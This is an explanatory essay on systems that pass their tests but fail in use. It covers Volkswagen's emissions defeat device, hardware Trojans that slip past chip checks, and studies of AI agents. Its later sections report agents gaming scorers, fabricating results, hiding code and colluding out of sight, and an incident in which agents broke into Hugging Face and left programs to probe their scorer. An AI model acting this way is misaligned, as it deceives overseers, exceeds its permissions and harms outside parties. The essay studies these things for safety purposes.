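Test mode was the default because one kind of mistake mattered more than the other. If the software classified a real drive as a test, the car ran cleanly for a while, which did Volkswagen little harm. If it classified a test as a real drive, the car could fail. The detector could therefore misclassify some real drives as long as it did not misclassify a test.

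General Motors had earlier used a much simpler detector. From 1991 to 1995, it sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on, which cured a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. At the time, regulators tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

Volkswagen's detector became more elaborate over time. In the documents that Contag and colleagues studied, the distance check first appears in May 2007 with five profiles, and later versions have seven and then ten. The Passat software released in December 2014 had one profile so broad that it matched ten official tests. It would also have matched many ordinary drives, which is presumably why the engineers added a steering check. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for more than a second,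 the software ruled out that profile. CARB was already investigating Volkswagen when this version came out.

### What changed in road mode

The detection code output a single value, 1 for a test and 0 for the road. Many parts of the engine software used this value to choose between two groups of settings, including those for fuel injection and exhaust gas recirculation.

Recirculation sends some of the exhaust back into the engine. This greatly reduces NOx but produces more soot, which collects in a filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, although the company had to guarantee 120,000. Recirculating less exhaust on the road prolonged the filter's life but increased NOx emissions. Several models reportedly also injected less urea outside the test, so owners had to refill the tank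 less often.

The researchers wrote a program called CurveDiff to find out how widespread the detector was. It searches a complete copy of the control unit's software, called a firmware image, for places where the code looks up a value on each of two curves for the same moment and checks whether a third value lies between them. It then compares the curves with the distances that official tests prescribe.

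CurveDiff analysed 924 of the team's 963 images and found a potential defeat device in 406, or 44 percent of those analysed. At least one test profile was active in 333 of these, while the rest had the code with every profile disabled. The researchers confirmed that the detector affected the choice of exhaust recirculation settings in 247 images. The images came from tuning enthusiasts and a Volkswagen repair portal, and some were successive versions of the same software, so the 44 percent is not an estimate for cars on the road.

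CurveDiff took less than two minutes per image on average, but it can find only detectors of this kind. Contag and colleagues had to find a different kind by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car's software cleared the NOx trap less often once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds. The European laboratory test lasted 1,180 seconds, so the software did not need to recognise it. A hidden circuit in a tampered chip may similarly stay inactive until testing is over. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels detected tests.

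Felix Domke, one of Contag's co-authors, went on to examine dozens of engine control programs. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, a later conference talk with Burger, he describes suspicious logic that courts more often than not confirmed to be a defeat device.

### Why repeating the test would not have helped

CARB's laboratory ran the FTP-75 test on car B three times, and the results differed by only a few thousandths of a gram per kilometre. The car stayed in test mode whenever the test was run correctly, so more runs would have given the same misleading result.

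Other official tests offered little more protection against cheating, because each had a published profile that engineers could store in the car's software. Software for an Audi A3 from July 2009 contained distance ranges that matched the FTP-75, US06, SC03 and four other tests. Car B's emissions on the US06 were about 97 percent below the limit.

West Virginia University's measurements worked because the cars followed routes that matched no stored profile. An unfamiliar speed profile on the test rollers would probably also have put the software in road mode, and two consecutive runs of the FTP-75 without switching off the engine might have done the same. But to try either test, someone would first have had to suspect that the software was tracking distance. A road test changes speed, steering, slope and temperature at once, so it can expose a detector even if the tester doesn't know which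 signal it uses.

Ofria's self-copying programs exploited the same weakness, though no one designed them to. They evolved to stop copying when they received test inputs. Some AI agents also detect that they are being tested. In each case, the test differs consistently from normal use, so the product or program can respond to the difference.

The earlier examples depended on simulator errors, as when Sims's swimmers scored well because the program miscalculated their motion. CARB's instruments, however, measured the Volkswagens' exhaust correctly. More precise instruments would not have closed the gap between test and road emissions, because the cars really were clean on the rollers.

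### Penalties and court rulings

In June 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to settle American claims over its 2-litre diesels. In January 2017, it agreed to plead guilty and pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, according to EPA's *Announcements for Volkswagen Violations*.

Criminal cases against individuals in Germany took much longer. In May 2025, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud. Two received prison sentences, the longer being four and a half years, and two received suspended sentences.

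The software update that Volkswagen issued to repair its cars kept exhaust recirculation fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and at altitudes below 1,000 metres. In July 2022, the European Court of Justice held that this too was a defeat device, and that a manufacturer cannot justify one that would operate for most of the year. In August 2025, it held that manufacturers can be liable for such a device whether it was in the car from the start or added by an update. German courts may limit a buyer's damages to 15 percent of the purchase price, if this compensates the buyer adequately.

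### On-road testing in Europe

"Dynamometer testing is just not enough anymore," Kirill Levchenko, another of Contag's co-authors, said in a UC San Diego news release. European regulators had reached a similar view before the scandal. A European Commission working group was considering tests with random speed profiles in the laboratory and portable instruments on the road. ICCT (2014) covered 15 diesel cars and 97 trips, and most of its road measurements came from members of this group.

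The European Union's Real Driving Emissions rules require cars to pass a trip on public roads in addition to the laboratory test. The rules have applied to new car models since September 2017 and to all new cars since September 2019. A trip lasts 90 to 120 minutes and is divided about equally between city streets, country roads and motorways. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so a manufacturer cannot store its exact profile in advance.

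The rules first allowed diesel cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, or 168 milligrams. Regulators later reduced the factor to 1.43 and then to 1.1. The two Volkswagens in the West Virginia study would probably have failed even the first limit, since their lowest average on any of the five routes was 344 milligrams.

However, the rules limit which trips count. The temperature must be between −7 and 35 °C, the road no higher than 1,300 metres, and the total climb less than 1,200 metres per 100 km. The mountain route near Los Angeles reached 1,320 metres and climbed about 1,000 metres in 59 km, so it would not have qualified. It was the only route on which car C greatly exceeded the emissions limit, so a car can pass a valid road test and still pollute heavily on a drive the rules exclude.

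These limits are public, like the FTP-75 profile. A manufacturer could keep the emission controls fully on within the limits and weaken the controls outside them, without having to recognise a particular test. Software might also detect the portable instruments by their weight or their effect on the exhaust. Independent testers make both strategies riskier by measuring on routes and in weather that the manufacturer does not choose, but a result obtained outside the official limits does not by itself fail the car.

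## Chip tampering that design simulations do not show

Volkswagen's test detector was part of the engine software, so researchers with a copy of that software could find it. But a chip can contain a change that appears in none of its designers' files. Most companies that design chips pay another company, called a foundry, to manufacture them, and someone there could alter a design after its owners have finished checking it. A malicious change to a chip is usually called a hardware Trojan.

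When Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013) presented *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, nobody had found a hardware Trojan outside academic research. Demonstrations like theirs show which changes a check can miss, but not how often anyone makes those changes.

### What each check leaves out

Engineers first describe a chip's logic in a language that resembles a programming language. Software converts this description into a list of gates and connections, then into a layout that specifies every shape the foundry must make. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes checks at each stage.

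| Check | What engineers examine | What the check leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the logic | Whether the gates produce the right 0s and 1s | Voltages, charge, heat and power consumption |
| Timing check | Whether signals arrive in time | Everything about a signal except its value and delay |
| Layout check | Whether the shapes match the list of gates and follow the foundry's rules | How the circuit behaves when it runs |
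| Analogue simulation | Voltages and currents in selected parts | The rest of the chip, and anything missing from the models of its components |
| Test of the finished chip | Outputs for chosen inputs | Other inputs, and any effect that testers do not measure |

Analogue simulators such as SPICE are more detailed but slow. Yang and colleagues write that simulating a whole processor this way for thousands of clock cycles is impractical. Logic simulators can run long sequences of instructions but do not model voltages. Engineers can therefore miss an effect that depends on both such a sequence and the voltages in one small part of the chip.

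Testing a finished chip involves all the real physics, but testers cannot try every input. A circuit with a 128-bit input has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years.

Factory tests are designed mainly to find manufacturing defects, which arise by accident. A person who tampers with a chip can choose a change that the test inputs are unlikely to reveal.

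### A processor with one extra gate

Yang and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, took the position of an attacker at the foundry. They assumed that the original design was correct and that the layout matched it. They added a circuit as small as a single gate to a simple open-source processor of about 100,000 gates. The circuit responded to charge that built up during an unusual pattern of activity. A program that produced this pattern gained privileges normally reserved for the operating system.

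This showed that a chip with correct digital logic can still behave in other ways that matter. Communications of the ACM quoted Milos Prvulovic, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, as saying that even most security researchers had assumed hardware works exactly as specified.

No available simulator could model the whole attack, so the researchers had the processor manufactured. The attack worked on all ten chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, each from a different field, did not set it off at any of these temperatures.

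The chip also passed a check of its power consumption. It used between 16 and 24 milliwatts while running programs, and the researchers estimated by simulation that the added circuit used at most half a microwatt, or about 0.003 percent of that. Switching programs changed the chip's power use far more than the added circuit did.

Five programs are a small sample, and a commercial manufacturer would run many more tests. But the researchers had to write special code to produce the necessary activity, so ordinary test software would probably not have produced it either. They also argue that their change would escape most other known defences, mainly because it is so small. For example, the inventors of one method said it works only if a Trojan makes up at least 0.01 percent of a circuit, and one gate in 100,000 is 0.001 percent. Yang and colleagues did not try these defences on their chips.

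### A change with no new parts

Becker and colleagues altered the dopants in some of a chip's existing transistors, without adding anything to the chip. Dopants are impurities that manufacturers put into silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The wiring and the other layers that inspectors usually photograph stayed the same, so the chip could look like its layout without working like it.

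The researchers first altered a random number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make secret keys, which are safe only if nobody can guess them. The altered generator could have as few as 32 bits of real randomness instead of 128. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker's computer to try them all.

The altered generator still passed two tests, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors*. One was a set of statistical tests from the US standards institute NIST, which look for patterns in the numbers. A generator that scrambles its output well can pass them even if it started from few possibilities. The other was the chip's built-in self-test, which runs the generator on a fixed input and compares a checksum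 of the result with the expected one. A checksum is much shorter than the data it summarises, so a wrong result can have the right checksum. The designers allowed no other functional test, for security reasons.

In a second demonstration, Becker and colleagues changed how much power part of an encryption circuit consumed. The circuit's outputs remained correct for every input, so it would have passed even a complete functional test. Someone who knew about the change could work out the secret key by measuring the circuit's power consumption.

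Becker and colleagues thought an attacker would in practice struggle most to understand the design and learn how the manufacturer tests it. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew nothing about the tests and relied on the activating pattern being rare.

The claim that dopant changes are extremely hard to photograph was refuted after about a year. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) removed the upper layers of a chip that used the same principle and could distinguish all four combinations of dopants with an electron microscope. This took up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer does. That would follow if the magnification had to be four times as high, since each image would then cover a sixteenth of the area. A routine inspection can therefore miss dopant changes that a sufficiently thorough one would find.

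### Thompson's physics, used on purpose

Thompson's tone detector also depended on physics that the digital model leaves out, but his search found it by trial and error, whereas Yang and colleagues used charge because they knew that digital simulators omit it.

Their circuit was also much less sensitive to temperature than Thompson's tone detector. Nobody managed to reproduce the tone detector's behaviour in simulation, but SPICE, which they had used to help design their own circuit, predicted how much activity would trigger it to within about 16 percent of the measured averages. SPICE was much less accurate about how long one version of the circuit would hold its charge, which turned out to be only a quarter of the simulated time. An engineer who knows where to apply a more detailed simulator can therefore still predict physics that digital checks omit.

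### Measuring power and radio emissions

Many proposed detection methods use side channels, which are physical quantities such as power consumption, heat and electromagnetic radiation that reveal something about a chip's activity. Testers traditionally compare a suspect chip with a trusted reference chip, called a "golden" chip. A buyer may not have one, especially if one foundry made all the chips. Testers could measure a few chips and then take them apart to confirm that they were clean, but this requires the original layout and expensive equipment.

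*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) needs trusted chips only for training. The study used public recordings of an FPGA encryption circuit's power consumption, with and without each of eight Trojans that leak the secret key. For each recording, a program calculated how strongly the power varied at different frequencies, and a neural network then predicted whether a Trojan was present. The network was right 92.3 percent of the time for active Trojans and 89.6 percent for dormant ones, which had not yet started to leak the key. Accuracy for dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3 to 100 percent, and the easiest to detect had parts that kept switching.

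These results probably overstate how well the method would work on unknown chips. Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each Trojan and tested it on more recordings of the same one. All the recordings came from a single FPGA at 25 °C. When they altered the test recordings to imitate differences between chips, accuracy for dormant Trojans fell to 84.1 percent with 15 percent variation and to 80.4 percent with 20 percent.

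A test with 90 percent accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose one chip in 1,000 has a Trojan, and the test correctly classifies 90 percent of clean chips and the same share of altered ones. In a batch of 1,000, it would flag about 100 clean chips and probably the altered one. Repeating the measurement would reduce random errors, but it would not help with a clean chip whose power consumption is always unusual.

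*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) describes a way to detect Trojans without a trusted chip or any information about the design. The researchers record a chip's electromagnetic emissions during many operations, and a program groups the recordings by similarity. The largest group counts as normal, and a second group suggests a Trojan if it is large and distinct enough. They tested the method on four Trojans in an encryption circuit on an FPGA. In a run of 1,000 inputs, the recordings made while the first Trojan was active formed a clearly separate group.

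They report measures of confidence instead of rates of missed Trojans and false alarms. Detection also requires the Trojan to activate often during the test. Their rule treats a chip as not suspicious if less than about 20 percent of the recordings are abnormal, although they expect that a Trojan may appear in only 2 to 5 percent. Yang and colleagues' extra gate would not appear in the recordings unless the test happened to include the unusual activity that triggers it.

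### Photographing the silicon

Inspectors can also compare images of a chip with its layout, which removes the need for a trusted chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this comparison would reveal that someone had swapped one standard cell for another. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble most of a digital chip. The researchers used electron-microscope images of four chips from successive generations, with characteristic dimensions of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

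Their method found every exchange that earlier researchers had planted in these chips. A more skilful attacker, however, would choose cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore examined the ten most similar pairs of cells with different functions in each generation:

| Generation | Exchanges the method would miss |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | Nearly all for one pair, almost none for the others |
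| 65 nm | About half for two pairs, roughly 20 percent or fewer for the other eight |
| 40 nm | Nearly all for one pair, with weaker results for a few others |
| 28 nm | Most for five pairs, far fewer for the other five |

The researchers attribute most of the difference between generations to the cells themselves, although poor images contributed at 65 nanometres. Sharper or more specialised imaging might distinguish some of the pairs that looked identical. Designers can also avoid the problem by leaving those cells out of sensitive chips. The study covered only exchanged cells, so its results do not apply to extra gates or altered dopants.

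This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could alter only some of the chips in a batch. If 5 chips out of 100 contain a Trojan and inspectors take 5 apart at random, the chance that all 5 are clean is 77 percent.

### Checking the chip while it runs

Yang and colleagues thought the best defence against their attack would be a trusted circuit that monitors the processor during use and raises an alarm when the processor's digital behaviour breaks the specification. Such a circuit could detect the effect of the stored charge without having to detect the charge itself.

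*Detecting Hardware Trojans in Microprocessors via Hardware Error Correction Code-based Modules* (2025) describes a related idea, a checker that computes error-detecting codes from a processor's instructions. The researchers ran 10,000 trials with an active Trojan and 10,000 without. They argue that false alarms are mathematically impossible, but the checker missed some Trojans. Codes computed on 16-bit blocks missed more than codes on 8-bit or 32-bit blocks, contrary to the researchers' expectations. A checker that looks only at instructions might also miss an attack like Yang and colleagues', which changes the processor's privileges without changing the instructions.

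A foundry that tampers with a chip can also alter a monitor built into the same chip, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) notes.

*COVERT* (2026) states that existing detection methods need a trusted design for comparison, access to the chip's internal design, or permission to modify it. Someone who buys a finished processor usually has none of these. Tahghigh and Salmani's method avoids all three requirements, but only for Trojans that activate during the test.

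### What an attacker at the foundry can do

The attackers in these demonstrations had advantages that an ordinary designer lacks. Yang and colleagues altered the layout after the design company had approved it. The earlier simulations were accurate for the approved design, but the foundry built a different one, so this is not quite a false pass. Yang and colleagues point out that a change made during manufacture faces few checks, whereas a designer hiding the same gate from the start would have to explain it to colleagues or get it past the comparison between the layout and the list of gates.

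Yang and colleagues could confirm that their attack worked from start to finish only by testing it on a manufactured processor. They also found that one version held its charge for much less time than SPICE had predicted. Becker and colleagues do not report having a chip made, and Sugawara and colleagues later examined a chip and found that Becker's group had been wrong about what a microscope would show.

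## AI agents that reason about how they are scored

Volkswagen's engineers knew which tests their cars would face. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems can work this out for themselves comes from agents, which here means language models that can run commands, edit files and see the results.

An agent may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may also work out how the test is scored, and it may change its behaviour because of either discovery. These abilities do not always occur together. For example, Volkswagen's software detected the emissions test and changed how the car ran, but only its engineers knew what the regulators were measuring.

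Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. It doesn't require evaluation awareness, since an agent that finds an unprotected answer file can use it even if it doesn't suspect a test.

### Noticing a test

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a written rule against scheming before acting. OpenAI reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

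The models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Over the same training, they mentioned more often in this reasoning that they might be taking a test. The share of cases with such a mention rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent for o3 and from 0.9 to 5.5 percent for o4-mini. The largest increase, from 2 to 20.6 percent, came in an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve the model's abilities, with no safety training.

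These percentages are only an indirect measure of recognition. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it can suspect a test during real work. If the experimental model also mentioned tests in 20 percent of ordinary tasks, the 20.6 percent would show that it was suspicious, but not that it could tell tests from real work.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* also reports that removing or inserting sentences such as "This might be an alignment test" in the chain of thought changed how often the models took covert actions. This is better evidence than a correlation because only the chain of thought changed. It supports the researchers' view that recognising tests caused part of the fall in covert actions, but it doesn't show how large that part was.

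In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research adds that the team had removed examples mentioning tests from the data for the early stage of this training, but the mentions increased anyway. He also cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.5, whose mentions of testing rose during training to about the level of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Anthropic had changed the training procedure. He concludes that the increase is not just one laboratory's mistake.

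### Working out what a checker overlooks

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents exploit a scoring system when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek each attempted 40 tasks, such as searching logs, preparing data and making a program run faster. The instructions did not mention testing or oversight. The test software recorded every command the agents ran, and a program they could not access recalculated the correct answers.

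One task was to train a small statistical model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero opened the script that checked submissions and inferred that it looked for certain numbers in the report but never loaded the trained model. The agent made up plausible numbers and submitted them with an empty model file, which the script accepted. In its chain of thought, the agent described this as prioritising a valid submission because time was short. It exploited the gap in the check without any sign that it was thinking about who might be testing it.

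Thaman also ran harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities for exploits. The table gives the percentage of runs with an exploit for seven of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
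| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own. Thaman attributes the rise to exploits becoming attractive when they are simpler than the honest solution. Exploits also became more common when agents had to complete five or more steps in a row. The fifth step was the first that the scoring program graded on hidden data, so agents could no longer check their own work.

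DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. The contrast between them suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploits but does not prove it, because other parts of their later training also differed. All 13 models are older than those in METR's 2026 investigations, so the percentages are weak evidence of current rates.

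When Thaman restricted access to files, verified intermediate steps and protected the scoring code, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents still completed 82.8 percent of tasks, compared with 83.2 percent before, so they had mostly not needed the exploits.

Some exploits are less troubling than the word suggests. In a log-searching task, o3 found a file of precomputed answers beside the logs and copied them with two commands, while solving the task honestly takes about eight. The instructions did not mention the file, and a person in a hurry might have used it too. Thaman left such files in place because publicly available tests often include them.

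Among models that show their reasoning, 72 percent of the exploits came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient. A monitor that only reads the chain of thought would miss the other 28 percent. Even a stated justification may not be the real reason for the exploit, because models sometimes leave out what influenced an answer.

### Shortcuts that training can teach

A model can also exploit a checker without understanding how it works, much as Sims's creatures exploited the physics of his simulator. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of toy trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the direction, such as "trains with a red car go east." Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A checker that only compares each train's predicted direction with its actual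 direction accepts this list.

The researchers detected such answers by renaming the trains and changing nothing else. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. This test needs only the model's answer, so it works for commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

The GPT-5 family and Olmo3 produced lists of this kind, whereas GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models did not. GPT-5-mini produced more of them when given more computing time for reasoning, with none at the low setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 of these shortcut answers came from the test's ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones.

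Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one model with reinforcement learning, changing only the checker. With the checker that accepted lists, the gap between its scores and the scores after renaming grew during training, but with a checker that renamed the trains, the gap stayed near zero. The flaw in the checker therefore caused the shortcuts in this experiment. This could happen without the model understanding the flaw, because training makes any accepted answer more likely.

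GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list as a rule that named particular cars instead of their colours. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages models to conceal the shortcut. But the task asked for a rule, so the model may simply have put the list into the required format.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that shortcuts like these can generalize, as a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task and eventually as something it can manipulate. The train experiments cannot test this because they cover only one kind of problem, but some agents METR investigated explicitly discussed their evaluator.

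### Three estimates for one model

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tries to express a model's ability as a length of time. It gives the model software tasks and measures how long skilled people take to complete them. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of success is roughly

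p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where h is the time horizon and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The estimate becomes unstable when h is longer than most of the tasks, because it then depends heavily on the few long ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 45 percent of 16-hour tasks. A curve through these two points gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If the model instead completes 60 percent of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon is 50 hours, and at 67 percent it is about 290 hours.

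In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

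| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three estimates as robust. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the expected answer as doing the work. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

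The cheating shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could find out how some tasks were scored and use that information. METR also observed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment, but it gives no percentage to compare with the 20.6 percent from OpenAI's experimental run. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often the model cheats.

METR found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch more serious tendencies too. If a later model cheated much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. The fall in o3's covert actions is also ambiguous, because o3 may have learned to avoid detection.

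OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

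The ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a particular security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be attacked through the specified flaw, so an agent assigned one of these has no honest way to succeed.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours. They had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the right flag without attacking anything.

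The agents could apparently have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. Although OpenAI had not included such a check, the agents spent days trying to deceive it, alter the evidence they expected it to examine, or find out how it worked.

Several agents ran something like an experiment on the scorer. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it never sees the scorer work. These agents left behind small programs that would later report on the scorer to the message board. The reports could help only other agents, and leaving the programs risked spoiling the submission. One program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

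About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, looking for records or code that would explain the scoring. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer or its code, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in gaining credentials or computing resources. About 60 percent were mainly trying to understand or access the scorer, and about 30 percent were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records.

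These figures are uncertain because the researchers did not have time to inspect the classifications in detail, and the two main motives were often hard to separate. The classifier also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR reports that the classifier tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about and that the team could not rule out deliberate deception. However, the agents had been working on ways to fool the scorer for more than a day before the attack began, which supports the classification.

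The incident is the clearest evidence that current agents can form beliefs about a test and act on them, and it shows that those beliefs can be badly wrong. In at least 96 records, agents had falsified what a command appeared to do or return, apparently as small trials of the technique. They made no comparable effort to disguise their chains of thought, where anyone who read the full records could see their plans. METR is not sure why the agents expected the scorer to ignore that reasoning.

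We cannot estimate from this incident how often other agents would behave this way. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the main message board. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Many had impossible tasks and enough computing budget to keep trying for days, conditions that encourage cheating.

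The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely stopped them. Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer. Although Hugging Face suffered a break-in regardless of the motive, wanting a high score is different from wanting to damage the company.

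### From software tests to physical designs

All of this evidence concerns software tests. An agent that attacks a scoring program can often read the program's code or try something and see at once whether it worked. An agent that designs physical objects could do the same with a simulator, but it would not learn from the simulator how the object behaves once built.

No published study seems to have given a language model a physics simulator whose code it could read, asked it to design a physical object, and measured how often it exploited the simulator's errors. Google's solar-panel project comes close, but the researchers do not say whether the model saw the simulator's code. The AI agent in the Agentic RSR project wrote control programs for existing robot arms rather than designing a physical object.

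Researchers could adapt Helff and colleagues' renaming test by rotating an entire simulated scene, including the sun or the direction of gravity. The rotation should not change how well a design works, so if the score drops, the design probably depends on how the simulator divides up space or rounds its numbers. The test would not reveal a design that works only because the simulator leaves out some physics.

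## Could an AI designer pass the simulator and fail reality on purpose?

No published experiment has tested whether an AI system can produce a harmful false pass on purpose. The argument that a strategic designer could do so has five premises:

1. The designer knows what the simulator leaves out.
2. It predicts how its design will behave when built better than the testers do.
3. The task leaves enough freedom for some of the designs that pass to be harmful.
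4. The designer wants an outcome that the testers would reject.
5. The testers approve the design and someone builds it.

All five premises held for Volkswagen's engineers. They knew the test's fixed speed profiles and how the cars would behave outside them, and they could hide a detector among the many settings of the engine software. They wanted savings that regulators would have rejected, and the cars went on sale. So people can deliberately design a product to pass its test and fail in use when they understand the product well. For an AI system that designs new objects, any of the premises could be false.

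### Testing the premises

Knowing what the simulator omits is the easiest condition to meet. MuJoCo's documentation describes its soft contact, and engineers commonly know that logic simulators ignore voltages. This information may be in a language model's training data. The model is less likely to have information about how a particular group of testers will use their tools. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist.

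Predicting physical behavior better than the testers is a harder condition to meet, but an advantage on a single effect is enough if the testers don't examine it. The Michigan researchers who hid a gate in a processor had an advantage because they knew where to apply well-known facts about stored charge.

How much a designer can hide depends on the task. Two numbers described each gait of Mouret and colleagues' four-legged robot, which left little room for a hidden function. A processor with 100,000 gates has far more room, and adding a single gate was enough to hide one.

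Harmful intent has the least evidence. No documented AI system has designed a physical object to hurt someone, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack focused mostly on their scorer. But the premise does not require malice, because a designer that pursues a high score without regard for fire risk already has a goal the testers would reject. The goal can also come from a person. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) lists targeted manipulation as one reason an AI system might not carry out a design task as intended, alongside misalignment between the system's interpretation of its objectives and what people meant.

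Approval may become easier to get as AI systems produce more designs. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) notes that the faster AI generates hardware, the more effort verification takes. Reviewers usually trace a colleague's reasons and compare the design with ones they know. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, warns that these checks fail when an AI agent produces a working design that follows no recognisable pattern. Reviewers could reject every such design, but they would lose the unfamiliar solutions that make AI designers attractive.

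Most of the premises are connected. A more capable system would probably know more about simulators and predict physics better, and a record of good designs would make approval more likely. Harmful intent is the exception, because ability alone does not produce it.

### One design in a million

A numerical example shows how much intent matters. Suppose 10¹⁵ designs pass a simulator, and 10⁹ of them are harmful false passes. A search that ignores harm and picks a passing design uniformly at random has a one-in-a-million chance of picking one of these.

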